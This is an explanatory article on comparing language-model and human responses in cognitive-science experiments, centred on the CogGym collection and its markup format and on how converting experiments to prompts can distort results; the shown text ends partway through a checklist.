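# Comparing human and AI judgments on cognitive-science experiments

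## What comparing a model with people in an experiment means

Cognitive scientists study thinking by giving people small, controlled tasks and recording their answers. In the last few years, researchers have begun giving the same tasks to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and checking how closely their answers match people's. Some want to treat a model as a working hypothesis about the human mind. Others hope to try out an experiment on a model before paying participants, or to build assistants that people find easier to work with. All of these uses depend on how closely models respond as people do, and cognitive scientists still disagree about that.

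*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a platform for running such comparisons, gives a simple example. The participant sees a picture and reads that a ball hits a switch and a machine turns on. The participant then rates how much the ball caused the machine to turn on, using a slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Completely"), and says whether the ball, the switch or the machine was most responsible.

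All of this together is one trial, in which a participant sees something and gives one or more responses. The picture and the sentence are the stimulus, and the slider is the response scale. A full experiment has many trials, and the researcher deliberately changes something between them. In one version a single ball might hit the switch, and in another two balls might arrive at the same moment. Each version is a condition, and researchers usually want to know how the ratings change from one condition to another. People's ratings differ, so researchers mostly work with the average. If forty people see the one-ball trial and their ratings average 72, the human result for that trial is 72.

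To run a model on the same trial, software puts the instructions, the stimulus and the question into a prompt, and the model replies with a number. A single reply of 72 is weak evidence that the model responds as people do, since a model that always answered 72 would also give it. The evidence is stronger if, over many trials, the model's ratings rise and fall where people's do. Behavioural alignment is the resemblance between a model's responses and people's in the same experiment, whether or not the responses are correct.

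The model's training also matters. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes the output as a probability for every possible next word, given the words so far. A network with only this training is a base model. It will continue the ball question with whatever tends to follow such text, which could be a number or another question. Developers put most base models through post-training, in which they demonstrate or reward the kind of reply they want. This produces an assistant that follows instructions or a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Post-training can also change how much the answers resemble people's.

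### Correct, human-level and human-like

When someone reports that a model "does well" on a psychology experiment, the claim may be that its answers are correct, that it scores as high as people, or that it gives the answers people give. These come apart easily. The cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, shows how. In one puzzle a colony of bats keeps doubling and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. Many people halve the time and answer 30 days. The right answer is 59. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new puzzles of this type and gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models. Four of the rows look like this (the remaining answers were wrong in some other way):

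| | Correct | The tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

ChatGPT-4 is correct most often but resembles people least, because more than half of people's answers fall into the trap and none of its answers do. GPT-3-davinci-003, an older model that gets almost everything wrong, is closer to the human results, although it makes the human mistake more often than people do. People answer only 38% of these puzzles correctly, so ChatGPT-3.5 is well above human level even though it misses two puzzles in five.

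A model can also score better than people while using a different strategy. In the horizon task, a gambling game, a player chooses repeatedly between two options that pay out noisy rewards. The first four choices are forced, and in some games they show one option three times and the other only once. The player then has either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar option to learn about it only makes sense with six choices left, because the player can then use what it reveals. People do explore more in the longer games, which psychologists call directed exploration. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 a text version of the task and measured regret, the gap in expected reward between the best option and the one the player chose. GPT-3 did better than people, with an average regret of 2.72 compared with 3.24, but it showed no directed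 exploration. It tended to stay with whichever option it had already seen more often, even when it had no reason to.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure only whether an AI system performs at human level. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on a broad set of unpublished tasks covering each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score on a faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample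 on each.

Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that their taxonomy covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does it. They also say that a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, should be evaluated separately. A system could therefore reach the 99th percentile on every faculty while using methods no person uses and making errors no person makes. The percentile also depends on which people took the tests. If they were all university graduates, the system's percentile would probably be lower, even if its answers stayed the same.

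A more basic limit is that a system can outperform people only on questions where some answers are better than others. On the bat puzzle, 59 is a better answer than 30. On the ball question, a rating of 80 is no better than a rating of 70, so a percentile can't measure performance on it.

### Questions with no answer key

In the ball example, it is clear that the ball hit the switch and the machine came on. The slider measures how large a share of the causation people would assign to the ball, and the only way to find that out is to ask them. The same is true of how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to a bad outcome, and of whether breaking a rule was permissible in the circumstances. It is also true of language. Someone who complains that a meeting lasted a thousand years doesn't mean it literally, and what the sentence conveys depends on how listeners interpret it.

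Cognitive-science experiments often ask questions that have no answer key. Of the 258 experiments that Wu and colleagues collected, only 11 had accuracy figures in the original paper. On those 11, people averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few experiments, only a large difference would be. Some of the other experiments concern physical events and could in principle have an answer key. Many others ask for judgments of responsibility, permissibility or meaning, for which people's responses are the only available reference.

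Using people's responses as a reference for comparison does not automatically make them the standard for how a model should respond. A model that reproduces the average rating of blame has high behavioural alignment with the people who gave the ratings. The claim that it ought to judge as they do is a separate one, about alignment with human judgment.

Many AI benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, assign each question of this kind one official answer. Researchers tested how well these answers match people's judgments by giving participants items from nine existing benchmarks. Participants rated options on a scale from 1 to 100 rather than choosing one, then rated their own confidence. The researchers counted a participant as agreeing with the benchmark if the rating fell on the same side of the scale as the official label or, for items with several options,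 if the official option got the highest rating.

Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions and 82% on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. It was 72% or 73% on moral permissibility, irony, dark humour and reasoning about fantasy worlds, and 68% on everyday social situations. It was 53% on a set of ambiguous stories and 45% on judging whether a message is supportive. The unweighted average across the nine is about 70%, so a model that answered just as these participants did would score about 70% on the benchmark, and the lost marks would be counted as the model's failure.

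The participants also disagreed with each other. Many ratings fell in the middle of the scale, where there is no official label, and people often reported high confidence in them. Ratings clustered at both ends of the scale for some irony items, such as the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." In another item, Jan searched a house because she was scared that a robber could be there, and participants rated three possible reasons for her search. The official answer was that she was afraid of criminals, but most participants found all three options highly likely, including that she wanted to be safe.

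Low agreement by itself could come from a bad label, an ambiguous item or careless participants. The confidence ratings suggest that carelessness doesn't fully explain it, since people who split into two groups, each sure of its reading, are not guessing. For items like these, the spread of human answers is part of the result, and researchers lose it if they use a single label.

### The first comparisons, 2022 to 2024

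Binz and Schulz began with twelve short problems, most of them famous. In one, people read about Linda, who is outspoken, bright and politically active, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people choose it, and so did GPT-3. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly and made the mistake that people commonly make on the other six.

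GPT-3's score of twelve out of twelve is weaker evidence that it resembles people than it sounds, because the scoring counted every correct answer as something a person could have said. In a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over, for example, GPT-3 picked the accepted answer, A and 7, although most people pick A and 4. A program with flawless logic would also have scored twelve out of twelve. People differ from such a program in their proportion of right and wrong answers across many participants, which one reply per problem cannot show.

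Binz and Schulz also distrusted the result, for different reasons. The problems are so well known that GPT-3's training text probably included them or close variants, which researchers call contamination. Small changes to the problems also led GPT-3 to wrong answers. When they listed the same cards in a different order, it chose A and K. Another problem states that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When they asked how likely it was that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. Partly because of this, they moved on to tasks that a program generates trial by trial, like the horizon task. GPT-3's results on these were mixed. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, it did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of six classic human biases. In a test of cause and effect, it failed to use what it had been told about which substance produced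 which.

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote their puzzles from scratch to avoid contamination and tested ten models. The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. Larger ones made the mistakes the puzzles were designed to provoke, and did so more often than people. The ChatGPT models largely avoided these mistakes. The same happened on fifty trick questions of another type, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3-davinci-003 fell for 72% of these, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly. The human-like errors were therefore specific to one generation of models, and a paper that tested only GPT-3 would have missed that they largely disappeared in the next.

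The more recent *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian, and found that the models still show a human bias when they judge how frequent certain words are. On a logic task in which people tend to look only for confirming evidence, the models were more accurate than people in every condition but one.

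Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) made the comparison systematic in *CogBench*, running 40 models through seven experiments and taking ten behavioural measures, such as how strongly a player explores or how much risk it accepts. They separated these measures from the task scores and scaled both so that 0 is a random player and 1 is the average person. Of seven well-known models, none resembled people on most of the behavioural measures, even though almost all of them outscored people on the horizon task. In another experiment, the player pumps up a balloon for rewards and loses everything if it bursts. Meta's LLaMA-2-70 and its post-trained chat version earned the same score on this task, even though one never took a risk and the other always risked everything.

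By this point a reader could find a study to support almost any view. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, from 2024, found that most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones that human biases produce. The model with the most human-like bias, GPT-3.5, showed it in 21.7% of its responses. Hagendorff and colleagues had found the human mistake in 80% of one model's answers. The two studies used different models, puzzles and ways of sorting the answers, so their figures do not contradict each other, but nobody could combine them into a general finding either.

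Wu and colleagues complain that most studies in the field covered one topic, used their own set-up and tested a few models at one moment, and that new releases soon made the conclusions outdated. Coda-Forno and colleagues had partly solved this problem by giving many models the same tests, but their seven experiments were all in text and all concerned learning and decision-making, not blame or what a speaker means. A general answer would require testing the same models on hundreds of different experiments, in a common format that lets researchers rerun everything when a new model comes out.

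## What a machine-runnable experiment must contain

An experiment is machine-runnable if software can administer it from the first instruction to the last answer without anyone making further decisions. The software needs everything the original participants saw, in the right order, including each question and the answers they could choose from. Few published experiments provide all of this. When something is missing, a researcher has to guess it or ask whoever ran the study.

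### Why the paper and its code are not enough

Journal articles describe a procedure in enough detail for readers to judge the findings, but usually not enough for a computer to repeat it. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical phrase "tasks were counterbalanced in order and randomized across conditions". A reader learns from this that the researchers took care over the order, but a program also needs the specific orders and the method of assigning people to them. It needs the exact wording of each question too, which may be in a figure or an appendix, or missing from the article.

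Liu and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to reconstruct a study from its paper and supplementary files. When the tool can't find a detail, it flags the gap for a researcher instead of filling in a plausible value. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew well, in some cases their own. It flagged 98 issues, between 4 and 15 per study, so a person had to settle something in every study. A flag doesn't always mean that the paper is incomplete. In a demonstration on an old study of anchoring, where people estimate a quantity after considering a high or a low number, the model failed to read two values from a scanned table.

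The answers to these questions should be in the original code, and sometimes they are, but laboratories build experiments in many different systems. PsychoPy mostly runs on a laboratory's own computers, jsPsych is a JavaScript library for experiments in a web browser, Qualtrics is an online survey service, and some researchers write their own programs in MATLAB. Wu and colleagues, who had to work with all of these, report that many of the original repositories are outdated, incomplete or poorly documented. Even code that still runs has to be adapted for a language model, because it draws something on a screen and waits for a key press or a mouse click, whereas the model needs a prompt and returns text.

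Existing tools solve part of the problem. A PsychoPy experiment file describes each routine, such as one screen and its response, and a flow that orders the routines and marks which ones repeat. Another laboratory with the file can run the same experiment on new people. The Experiment Factory, from Stanford University, packaged browser experiments, many of them written with jsPsych, so that other groups could install and run them. Platforms such as oTree handle the rounds, roles and payoffs of economic games, in which several people interact.

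All of these assume a person sitting at a screen. They have no standard way to turn what is on the screen into a prompt, and no standard place for the original participants' answers, which each laboratory saves in its own arrangement of columns. To compare models with people on a hundred old experiments, all in working order, a researcher would still have to write a hundred sets of prompts and a hundred pieces of code to match the replies to the human data.

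### CogGym's collection

CogGym, which came out in September 2026, attempts to do this work once for everybody. Its senior authors, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum, are at MIT, and the rest of the team comes from about thirty institutions. The collection contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers, gathered from more than 30 laboratories that build computational models of human thought. The stimuli are text in 91 experiments, images in 82 and videos in 85. Earlier collections for language models covered only text.

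Most of the experiments concern commonsense reasoning, or how people use their intuitive theories of the physical and social world to solve everyday problems. In one, participants see pirates land on an island and walk past a map without picking it up, then rate how much the pirates already knew about where the treasure was. In another, participants look at an object under a cloth and decide which of two uncovered objects it is. Other experiments are about blame, emotions, probability or what a speaker means.

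The collection is unrepresentative of psychology as a whole, and Wu and colleagues call it a modest start. Memory and attention are not among its main topics. Laboratories that build computational models also tend to run experiments with many short, similar trials, each ending in a rating or a choice. CogGym's format handles these experiments best.

### The format, file by file

The format, Experiment Markup Language (EML), uses JSON, a plain-text notation in which every value has a label. Wu and colleagues' main design decision was to store an experiment as data rather than as a program, so different programs can use the same files to draw a web page, write a prompt or compare the answers. Each experiment has its own folder, with a written summary, a subfolder for any pictures and videos, and files for the configuration, instructions, trials and human data.

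The configuration file names the study and its paper and sets the order of events. It has one entry for each condition, and if there are several conditions, the software picks one at random for each participant. Each entry divides the trials into blocks, which are groups that stay together. Two switches control whether the software shuffles the blocks and whether it shuffles the trials within each block. CogGym's *File Specification* gives an example with a block of three trials and a block of two, in which only the order of the blocks is shuffled. About half the participants would see the block of three first, and everyone would see the trials within each block in the same order. A phrase like "counterbalanced in order" leaves out these details. The switches allow only a fixed order or a full shuffle, so a laboratory that used four particular orders would have to write a separate entry for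 each.

The instruction file holds everything participants see before the first real trial. It includes pages of explanation and can also include practice trials, which look just like the real ones and may end with feedback, and comprehension quizzes, which have a correct answer. In a sample quiz from CogGym, participants choose whether their main task is to click boxes quickly, work out what an agent wants or count circles.

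Each line of the trial file describes one trial and lists its stimuli and questions. A stimulus can be text, an image or a video. CogGym offers six ways to answer: one slider, several sliders, a choice of one option, a choice of several options, a ranking, or free text. The researcher can shuffle the options for each participant, or delay the questions for a set time after the stimulus appears. Every question that collects an answer has a tag, a short name such as "cause_rating".

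The human data come in two files. One contains averages, or the proportion of people who chose each option. The other contains individual answers, which researchers need to measure how much people disagreed. In CogGym's specification, the individual file lists answers by question and has no field for the order in which each person saw the trials, so researchers can't use it to check, for example, whether ratings drifted as people got tired.

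Each trial has an ID, which appears in the configuration file, the trial file and both data files, and each answer within a trial has its own tag. With the ID and the tag, anyone can find the question, what people answered and what a model answered. Every experiment uses this system, so the same scoring code works for all 258. The details of the format are not yet final. The documentation on CogGym's website calls it HEML, for Human Experiment Markup Language, and labels multiple-choice options by number, while the paper labels them by their wording.

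Writing these files by hand would be tedious. An experiment that combines four stories with three possible endings has twelve trials, and the trial file contains all twelve in full. The team therefore describes the experiment's design in a second format, Meta-EML. A Meta-EML specification sets out the conditions, the structure of a trial, the rules for shuffling, and the instructions, stimuli and answer formats. A program then compiles the specification, generating the detailed EML files much as a mail merge generates letters.

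An AI agent drafts the specification from the paper and the original materials, and notes anything it adapted or couldn't resolve. After compiling, it checks that the files follow the format and meet the constraints it found in the source, and that compiling again gives the same result. Converting one experiment takes about an hour on average. These automatic checks can't establish fidelity, which is how closely what participants see and are asked matches the original experiment. A file with the wrong question still compiles, so people have to compare the result with the original.

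### One trial, from file to data

The ball-and-machine trial is Wu and colleagues' worked example. It is one line in the trial file, with the ID "trial_001". CogGym's web software turns that line into a page for human participants. The harness, the software that handles the models, turns the same line into a prompt and reads the model's reply.

| | In the trial file | On a participant's screen | In a model's prompt |
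|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | The location of an image file | The picture, on the left | The picture, encoded as a string of characters |
| The sentence about the ball | The text | The text, after the picture | The same text |
| How much the ball caused the machine to turn on | A slider from 0 to 100 that starts at 50, with the tag "cause_rating" | A slider with its handle at 50 | The question, the meanings of 0 and 100, and a template for a number and a brief reason |
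| Which event was most responsible | Three options in a fixed order, with the tag "cause_choice" | Three options to click | The question, the three options and a template for the answer |

Every prompt opens with the same few lines, which tell the model that it is a participant in a cognitive-science experiment and must reply only in JSON. The experiment's instructions follow in plain text, and then the material in the last column of the table.

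Suppose a model replies with a rating of 80 and a short explanation. The harness extracts the 80 and stores it under the labels "trial_001" and "cause_rating". The sample human data has the average of forty people's ratings, 72.4, under the same two labels. For the other question, 70% of the people chose the ball, 25% the switch and 5% the machine. Wu and colleagues gave each trial to each model ten times, so if a model chose the ball in eight of the ten runs, its 80% would be compared with the human 70%.

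The two versions of the trial are close but not identical. A participant sees a slider handle at 50 and may leave it near there, while the model's prompt doesn't mention a starting point. The model also has to give a brief reason for its rating, and the participant doesn't. The harness sends each trial as a separate prompt and repeats the instructions every time, so the model's rating can't depend on earlier trials or on the trial order, which the configuration file controls. A participant remembers earlier trials and may well rate a ball's effect by comparing it with those.

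Even with a harness, a model can't do an experiment if it doesn't accept the type of stimulus used. Of the fifty models that Wu and colleagues tested, only Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models have results for the video experiments.

### Other ways to give a model an experiment

Other groups started from different materials and therefore preserve different things. *SweetBean* (Strittmatter and Musslick, 2025) is the closest to EML. It is a small programming language, built on Python, in which a researcher describes the sequence of events once. The software then produces either a jsPsych experiment for people or a text version for a language model. SweetBean is a tool for building experiments, not a collection of them, so the researcher has to supply the human data. Strittmatter and Musslick say it has fewer features than jsPsych or PsychoPy, and they recommend PsychoPy to anyone who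 needs precise timing.

SweetBean's tutorial *Generating Text-Based Experiments for LLMs* runs a task in which the word RED or GREEN appears in red or green letters. A plus sign before the word tells the participant to name the colour of the letters, and an x tells them to read the word. The F key stands for red and the J key for green. Unlike CogGym's harness, SweetBean gives the model the full history of the session, including the keys it has already pressed. On the eighth trial, the word GREEN appears in red letters after a plus sign, so the right key is F. The model pressed J, which would have been right after an x.

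People make this mistake too, but one wrong key press isn't evidence that the model made it for the same reason. People find it hard to name the colour because they can't help reading the word, and in this experiment they have only two seconds to respond. The text version keeps the rules of the task but removes most of what makes it difficult for people, because a language model receives the colour as more text and has no time limit.

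Unlike EML, SweetBean can also change what a participant sees based on the last response. In SweetBean's *LLM* tutorial, the participant sees "That was correct!" or "That was false!" after each key press. The researcher can type in the responses in place of the model to quickly check exactly what text the model will get.

Psych-101 and its successor, Psych-201, store what happened in an experiment rather than a specification for running it. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session in ordinary language, from the instructions to the last response. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) includes part of one. The participant saw compound words one at a time and pressed E if the word exists in English and R if it doesn't. They pressed R for "descentmajor", "bunkpunk" and "seaplane", E for "bloodshed", and R for "westscheme". The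 transcript keeps the response to "seaplane" even though it was a mistake, since seaplane is a real word.

Double angle brackets mark each key the person pressed. To test a model, the researchers feed it the transcript and measure how much probability it assigns to each marked key at that point. The model predicts this person's responses rather than taking the experiment itself. Before the model reaches "bloodshed", the transcript shows that the person rejected "seaplane", which is a clue that they may reject other real words.

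Transcripts keep the order of the trials, each person's earlier answers and any feedback. A transcript can cover any number of rounds, so Psych-201 includes repeated two-player games and many gambling tasks. The format is simple enough for laboratories to prepare their own data, with only a light review by the organisers, which has allowed the collection to grow. Psych-101, which *Centaur* introduced, has data from over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Psych-201 has 208,021 people and almost 26 million responses.

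A transcript has to put everything into words. Psych-201 includes experiments on judging brightness, for example, and a transcript can describe how bright something was but can't show it. A transcript also can't serve as an experiment for a new participant. If the original participant chose the left-hand slot machine, the transcript contains only that machine's payout, so a new participant who chose the right-hand machine would need a payout that nobody recorded.

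*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some of its makers with the reconstruction tool, starts from a published article and processes it in four steps, each with its own AI agent. The filter agent checks whether the article fully documents its materials and statistical tests, and whether the study can feasibly be simulated, which excludes brain scans and long training programmes. The extract agent collects the design, stimuli, participant demographics, tests and human results. People review the output of both steps. The execute agent writes code that generates the trials, builds the prompts and records the replies, and a shared engine runs this code the same way for every study. Code from the evaluate step then runs the article's own statistical tests on the simulated participants' answers.

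The first version contains 12 well-known studies. A later paper, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), adds the condition that a hypothesis counts towards the score only if later human studies or meta-analyses support it. This avoids penalising a model for failing to show an effect that people don't reliably show either.

HumanStudy-Bench keeps the scientific question behind each study. In an anchoring experiment, for example, people who see a high number first give higher estimates than people who see a low one, and the pipeline tests whether simulated participants differ in the same way. EML stores the conditions and the ratings but has no file for the hypothesis or the test. But HumanStudy-Bench's human data consist of published results, such as means and test statistics. Without the individual answers, a researcher can't check whether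 the model's answers are spread out as people's were, or estimate how well two halves of the human sample would agree.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has AI agents take experiments in a web browser, where they look at the page and respond as an online participant would, so nobody has to turn the experiment into text. CogArena's *Try It Yourself* has ten tasks that anyone can play, and several depend on real time. In one, each harvest from a patch yields fewer apples, and the player can leave for a fresh patch, but the journey takes four seconds in some blocks and eight in others. In a memory test, fifty images appear for two and a half seconds each. After thirty seconds of arithmetic, the player has four seconds per trial to say whether an image is old or new. In another task, the player sees a cloud of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going.

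The agent uses the same screen as a person, so the test preserves timing, movement and interaction, but the results are harder to interpret. An agent that is slow to process the page could miss a four-second deadline even if it remembered the image perfectly. In the apple task, the wait matters to people because they would rather not spend eight seconds doing nothing, but it isn't clear that it matters to an agent.

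### What EML cannot yet express

EML handles experiments in which the researcher can write down every trial in advance. Wu and colleagues say it doesn't yet support repeated economic games, interactions between several participants, or tasks in which a stimulus depends on earlier responses. It can handle a game with a single decision, because no later trial depends on that decision.

The limit comes from the configuration file, which lists every trial before the participant starts. The software can shuffle the trials, but it can't pick or write the next one based on an answer. In the horizon task, the gambling game that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3, the player sees the reward from each choice before making the next. Six free choices between two options can go 64 different ways. A researcher could write out all 64, but the file can't specify which one to follow based on the player's choices.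 The balloon game in CogBench has the same problem, since what happens next depends on whether the player pumps or stops. CogGym therefore can't currently reproduce some of the best-known comparisons between models and people.

Games with several players are harder still. In the beauty contest, a classic economics experiment, each member of a group picks a number between 0 and 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction, such as two thirds, of the group's average. The group plays four rounds and sees the result after each, so what a player sees in the second round depends on everyone's choices in the first.

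The reconstruction tool that Liu and colleagues built can express this, because it represents a study as a Python program. The program communicates with participants through two operations, Show and Ask, and ordinary code handles everything else. The beauty contest becomes a loop that runs four times. Each pass asks every participant for a number, calculates the target, and shows the group the result. Each simulated participant has a private memory that carries over between rounds. The researcher can also ask a side question, perhaps about a player's strategy, and keep it out of that memory so it doesn't influence later choices.

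A program is more flexible than a data file but harder to check. Anyone can open an EML trial file and read every stimulus and question in the experiment. A program creates some of these only when it runs, and a mistake may appear only if a participant makes a particular series of choices. Wu and colleagues plan to extend EML to richer tasks, which will probably mean giving up some of this simplicity.

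CogGym analyses participants' answers but not their response times, and much of cognitive psychology depends on timing. In the task with the coloured words, most people usually press the right key, but they press it more slowly when the word and the colour conflict, and this delay is the main sign that the word interferes. In an experiment like this, a model could match people's answers almost perfectly without showing the effect the experiment was designed to measure. Recording how long the model takes wouldn't help much, since that depends largely on the computer it runs on and the length of its reply.

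## How conversion can change an experiment, and how that is checked

A converted experiment can pass every automatic check and still not show or ask what the original did. For example, if the converted question asks who was least responsible but the original asked who was most responsible, the page still loads, the model still replies, and the harness still stores the reply under the right label. The only sign of the error is that the model disagrees with people, which looks just like a real finding about the model.

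Mistakes of this kind do reach models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the first prompts for one study ran some sentences together and, more seriously, did not state that the chance of winning was 50%. The models answered anyway, and the researchers then corrected the prompts and reran the study. They could not rerun it on one base model, which its provider had withdrawn, so that model's results still come from the faulty prompts. One of the effects appeared with both versions of the prompts, so the omission may have done little harm, but the researchers could only find that out by running both.

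A faulty prompt can also get through a procedure meant to make results more robust. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced CognitivEval in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. It automatically rewrites each prompt in several ways so that a result doesn't depend on one wording. They used it to adapt five classic experiments, including the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the participant matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. Without being told which rule applies, the participant has to work it out from hearing whether each match was right, and the rule changes several times.

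The prompt printed in the paper gives an example of each rule, but the counting example is wrong. It matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is correct for the shape rule. The correct match for counting is two blue crosses. All three wordings of the prompt contain the mistake because the rewriting changed only the instructions. If the models received the prompts as printed, they started the test with false information about one of the rules.

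### What changes on the way

Rewording can add information as well as lose it. The original card prompt includes an instruction to try a different rule after getting a card wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the two paraphrases, one of which adds that the rule may change at any point. This is a substantial hint, because the test measures how well someone adapts to a change they have to discover.

Turning pictures into text changes what the participant has to notice. A person who sees two red circles on a card might not think of counting them, but the words "two red circles" give the number, colour and shape. The six models that de Langis and colleagues tested, all from 2024, sorted only 27% to 44% of the cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for typical adults, even though the text ought to make the test easier.

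The text format doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) gave a text version of the card test to seven small open models, which scored between 25% and 32%, where guessing would give 25%. Claude models that could reason before answering got about 65% right on a sample of 74 decisions, so the text must contain enough information to learn the rules. The comparison is rough, because the 74 decisions came from only two people's sessions and Hou extracted answers from the two groups of models in different ways.

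Converting an experiment to text can also add a difficulty that people never face. In the flanker task, another of the five experiments in CognitivEval, the participant presses one key for X or C and another for B or V, but must respond only to the middle letter of a row such as BBCBB. People get about 95% right even when the surrounding letters point to the wrong key. The models got about 40% to 60%, which is close to guessing. They may have had trouble ignoring the other letters, which is what the task is meant to measure, but de Langis and colleagues point out that they may also have had trouble identifying the middle letter, which people can see on a screen.

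A conversion can change the task even if it keeps every word. In the digit span test, people briefly see a list of digits and repeat it from memory, averaging about seven. The models repeated lists of fifty almost perfectly, but the digits were still in the prompt when the models answered, so the task was closer to copying than remembering. De Langis and colleagues accept that comparing memory in this way is flawed.

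Conversion can also easily remove practice rounds. In the n-back task, the participant sees letters one after another and says whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. People usually do a few short practice rounds with an experimenter first. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) gave models similar practice, with feedback, until they got two answers right in a row. After practice, Gemma 2 27B did better at two steps back but worse at three. A smaller model, Qwen 1.5 14B, never got two in a row within ten attempts, which suggests that it hadn't understood the task. Without the practice rounds, a researcher could easily have mistaken this lack of understanding for poor memory. Models in CogGym can't practise with feedback because each prompt covers a single trial.

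Showing each trial on its own also removes anything a participant would have carried over from earlier trials. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured this effect by having models choose between two actions with set probabilities, ten times in a row, either with or without a record of their earlier choices. When they had to choose each action half the time, Gemma 4 chose one of the actions 74% of the time without the record and 50% with it. For a model called Luna, the share fell from 94% to 55%. With the record, the models mostly alternated between the actions, so each choice was predictable from the one before and the models were not choosing more randomly. A researcher would conclude from the separate trials that Gemma 4 is biased towards one action, and from the sequence that it is balanced but predictable.

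The order of the options within a trial also matters. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire and a set of risk-taking measures that people had also taken. In one task, a choice between two lotteries, people saw the options in a random order on every trial, while the models saw a fixed order. Many models favour one label, or one end of a scale, whatever the question, so a fixed order can make a preference for the label B look like a preference for risk. On the personality questionnaire, this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

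Changing the response scale has similar effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes personality tests in which a model's profile changed when the scale ran in reverse or when the options were labeled with numbers instead of letters.

Hou's version of Mouselab, a planning game, combines two of these problems. The player uncovers hidden rewards along several routes before taking one. Four of the open models stopped immediately in every game and earned nothing. They may have seen no value in looking, or they may have picked "Stop" because it was always the first option on the list. In the original game, people paid for each reward they uncovered, so they had to judge when looking further was no longer worth the cost. Hou's version dropped this charge, which made uncovering everything the best strategy. The highest-scoring open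 model came close to doing that and earned more than a player following a sensible rule for when to stop, but it was playing a different game from the one people had played.

### How far wording and format move results

CognitivEval makes thirty prompts for each task by combining three wordings with ten layouts, which differ in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. Scores on the flanker and card sorting tasks varied widely from prompt to prompt, and which model scored higher could also depend on the prompt. When either Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B led the other by at least ten percentage points on one prompt, there was a 16% chance that the other would lead by at least ten points on a different prompt.

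Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* tested ten models on 12 studies twice, once with no role and once with an instruction to act as a human participant in a psychological study. The instruction lowered agreement with the human findings, scored from 0 to 1, for eight models and raised it for two. Most changes were small, but Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.542 to 0.475. CogGym's prompt opens with a similar instruction.

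Small choices can also add up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated a well-known simulation under many configurations, with models standing in for survey respondents. It tested whether answers that go together in people's data also go together in the model's data. With the same human data throughout, the correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the configuration.

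Some findings hold across formats, which justifies more confidence in them than a result from a single format. Meyer and colleagues ran their tests under ten conditions, varying whether the model saw earlier items, how they read its answers, and the direction of the scale. In all ten, the models' answers looked consistent mainly when a test had few reverse-worded items, so that agreeing with everything counted as consistency.

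The CogGym team gave every model the same standard prompt. To check whether ten runs per trial were enough, they gave the text experiments to Gemma 4 26B up to fifty times. Its average agreement with people stayed at 0.48 or 0.49 however many runs they counted. But every run used the same wording, so this check can't show how much a different wording would change the score.

### How CogGym checks a conversion

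After an AI agent drafts the specification, CogGym displays it as a working web page. A researcher compares the page side by side with the original experiment, checking that the stimuli, instructions and response formats present the same information and questions. The researcher reports any differences to the agent, which revises the specification, and they repeat this until the researcher judges the copy faithful.

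The CogGym team then added two further layers of checks. In the first, agents compare the specification with the paper and its supplementary materials, the released data and, where it exists, the original code or survey. They go through ten points:

- how the experiment assigns participants to conditions
- which factors it varies and how they combine
- the number of trials
- how trials are grouped into blocks
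- the order of trials and any counterbalancing
- the content of the stimuli and whether they are text, images or video
- the type of response and what the points on the scale mean
- the instructions and cover story
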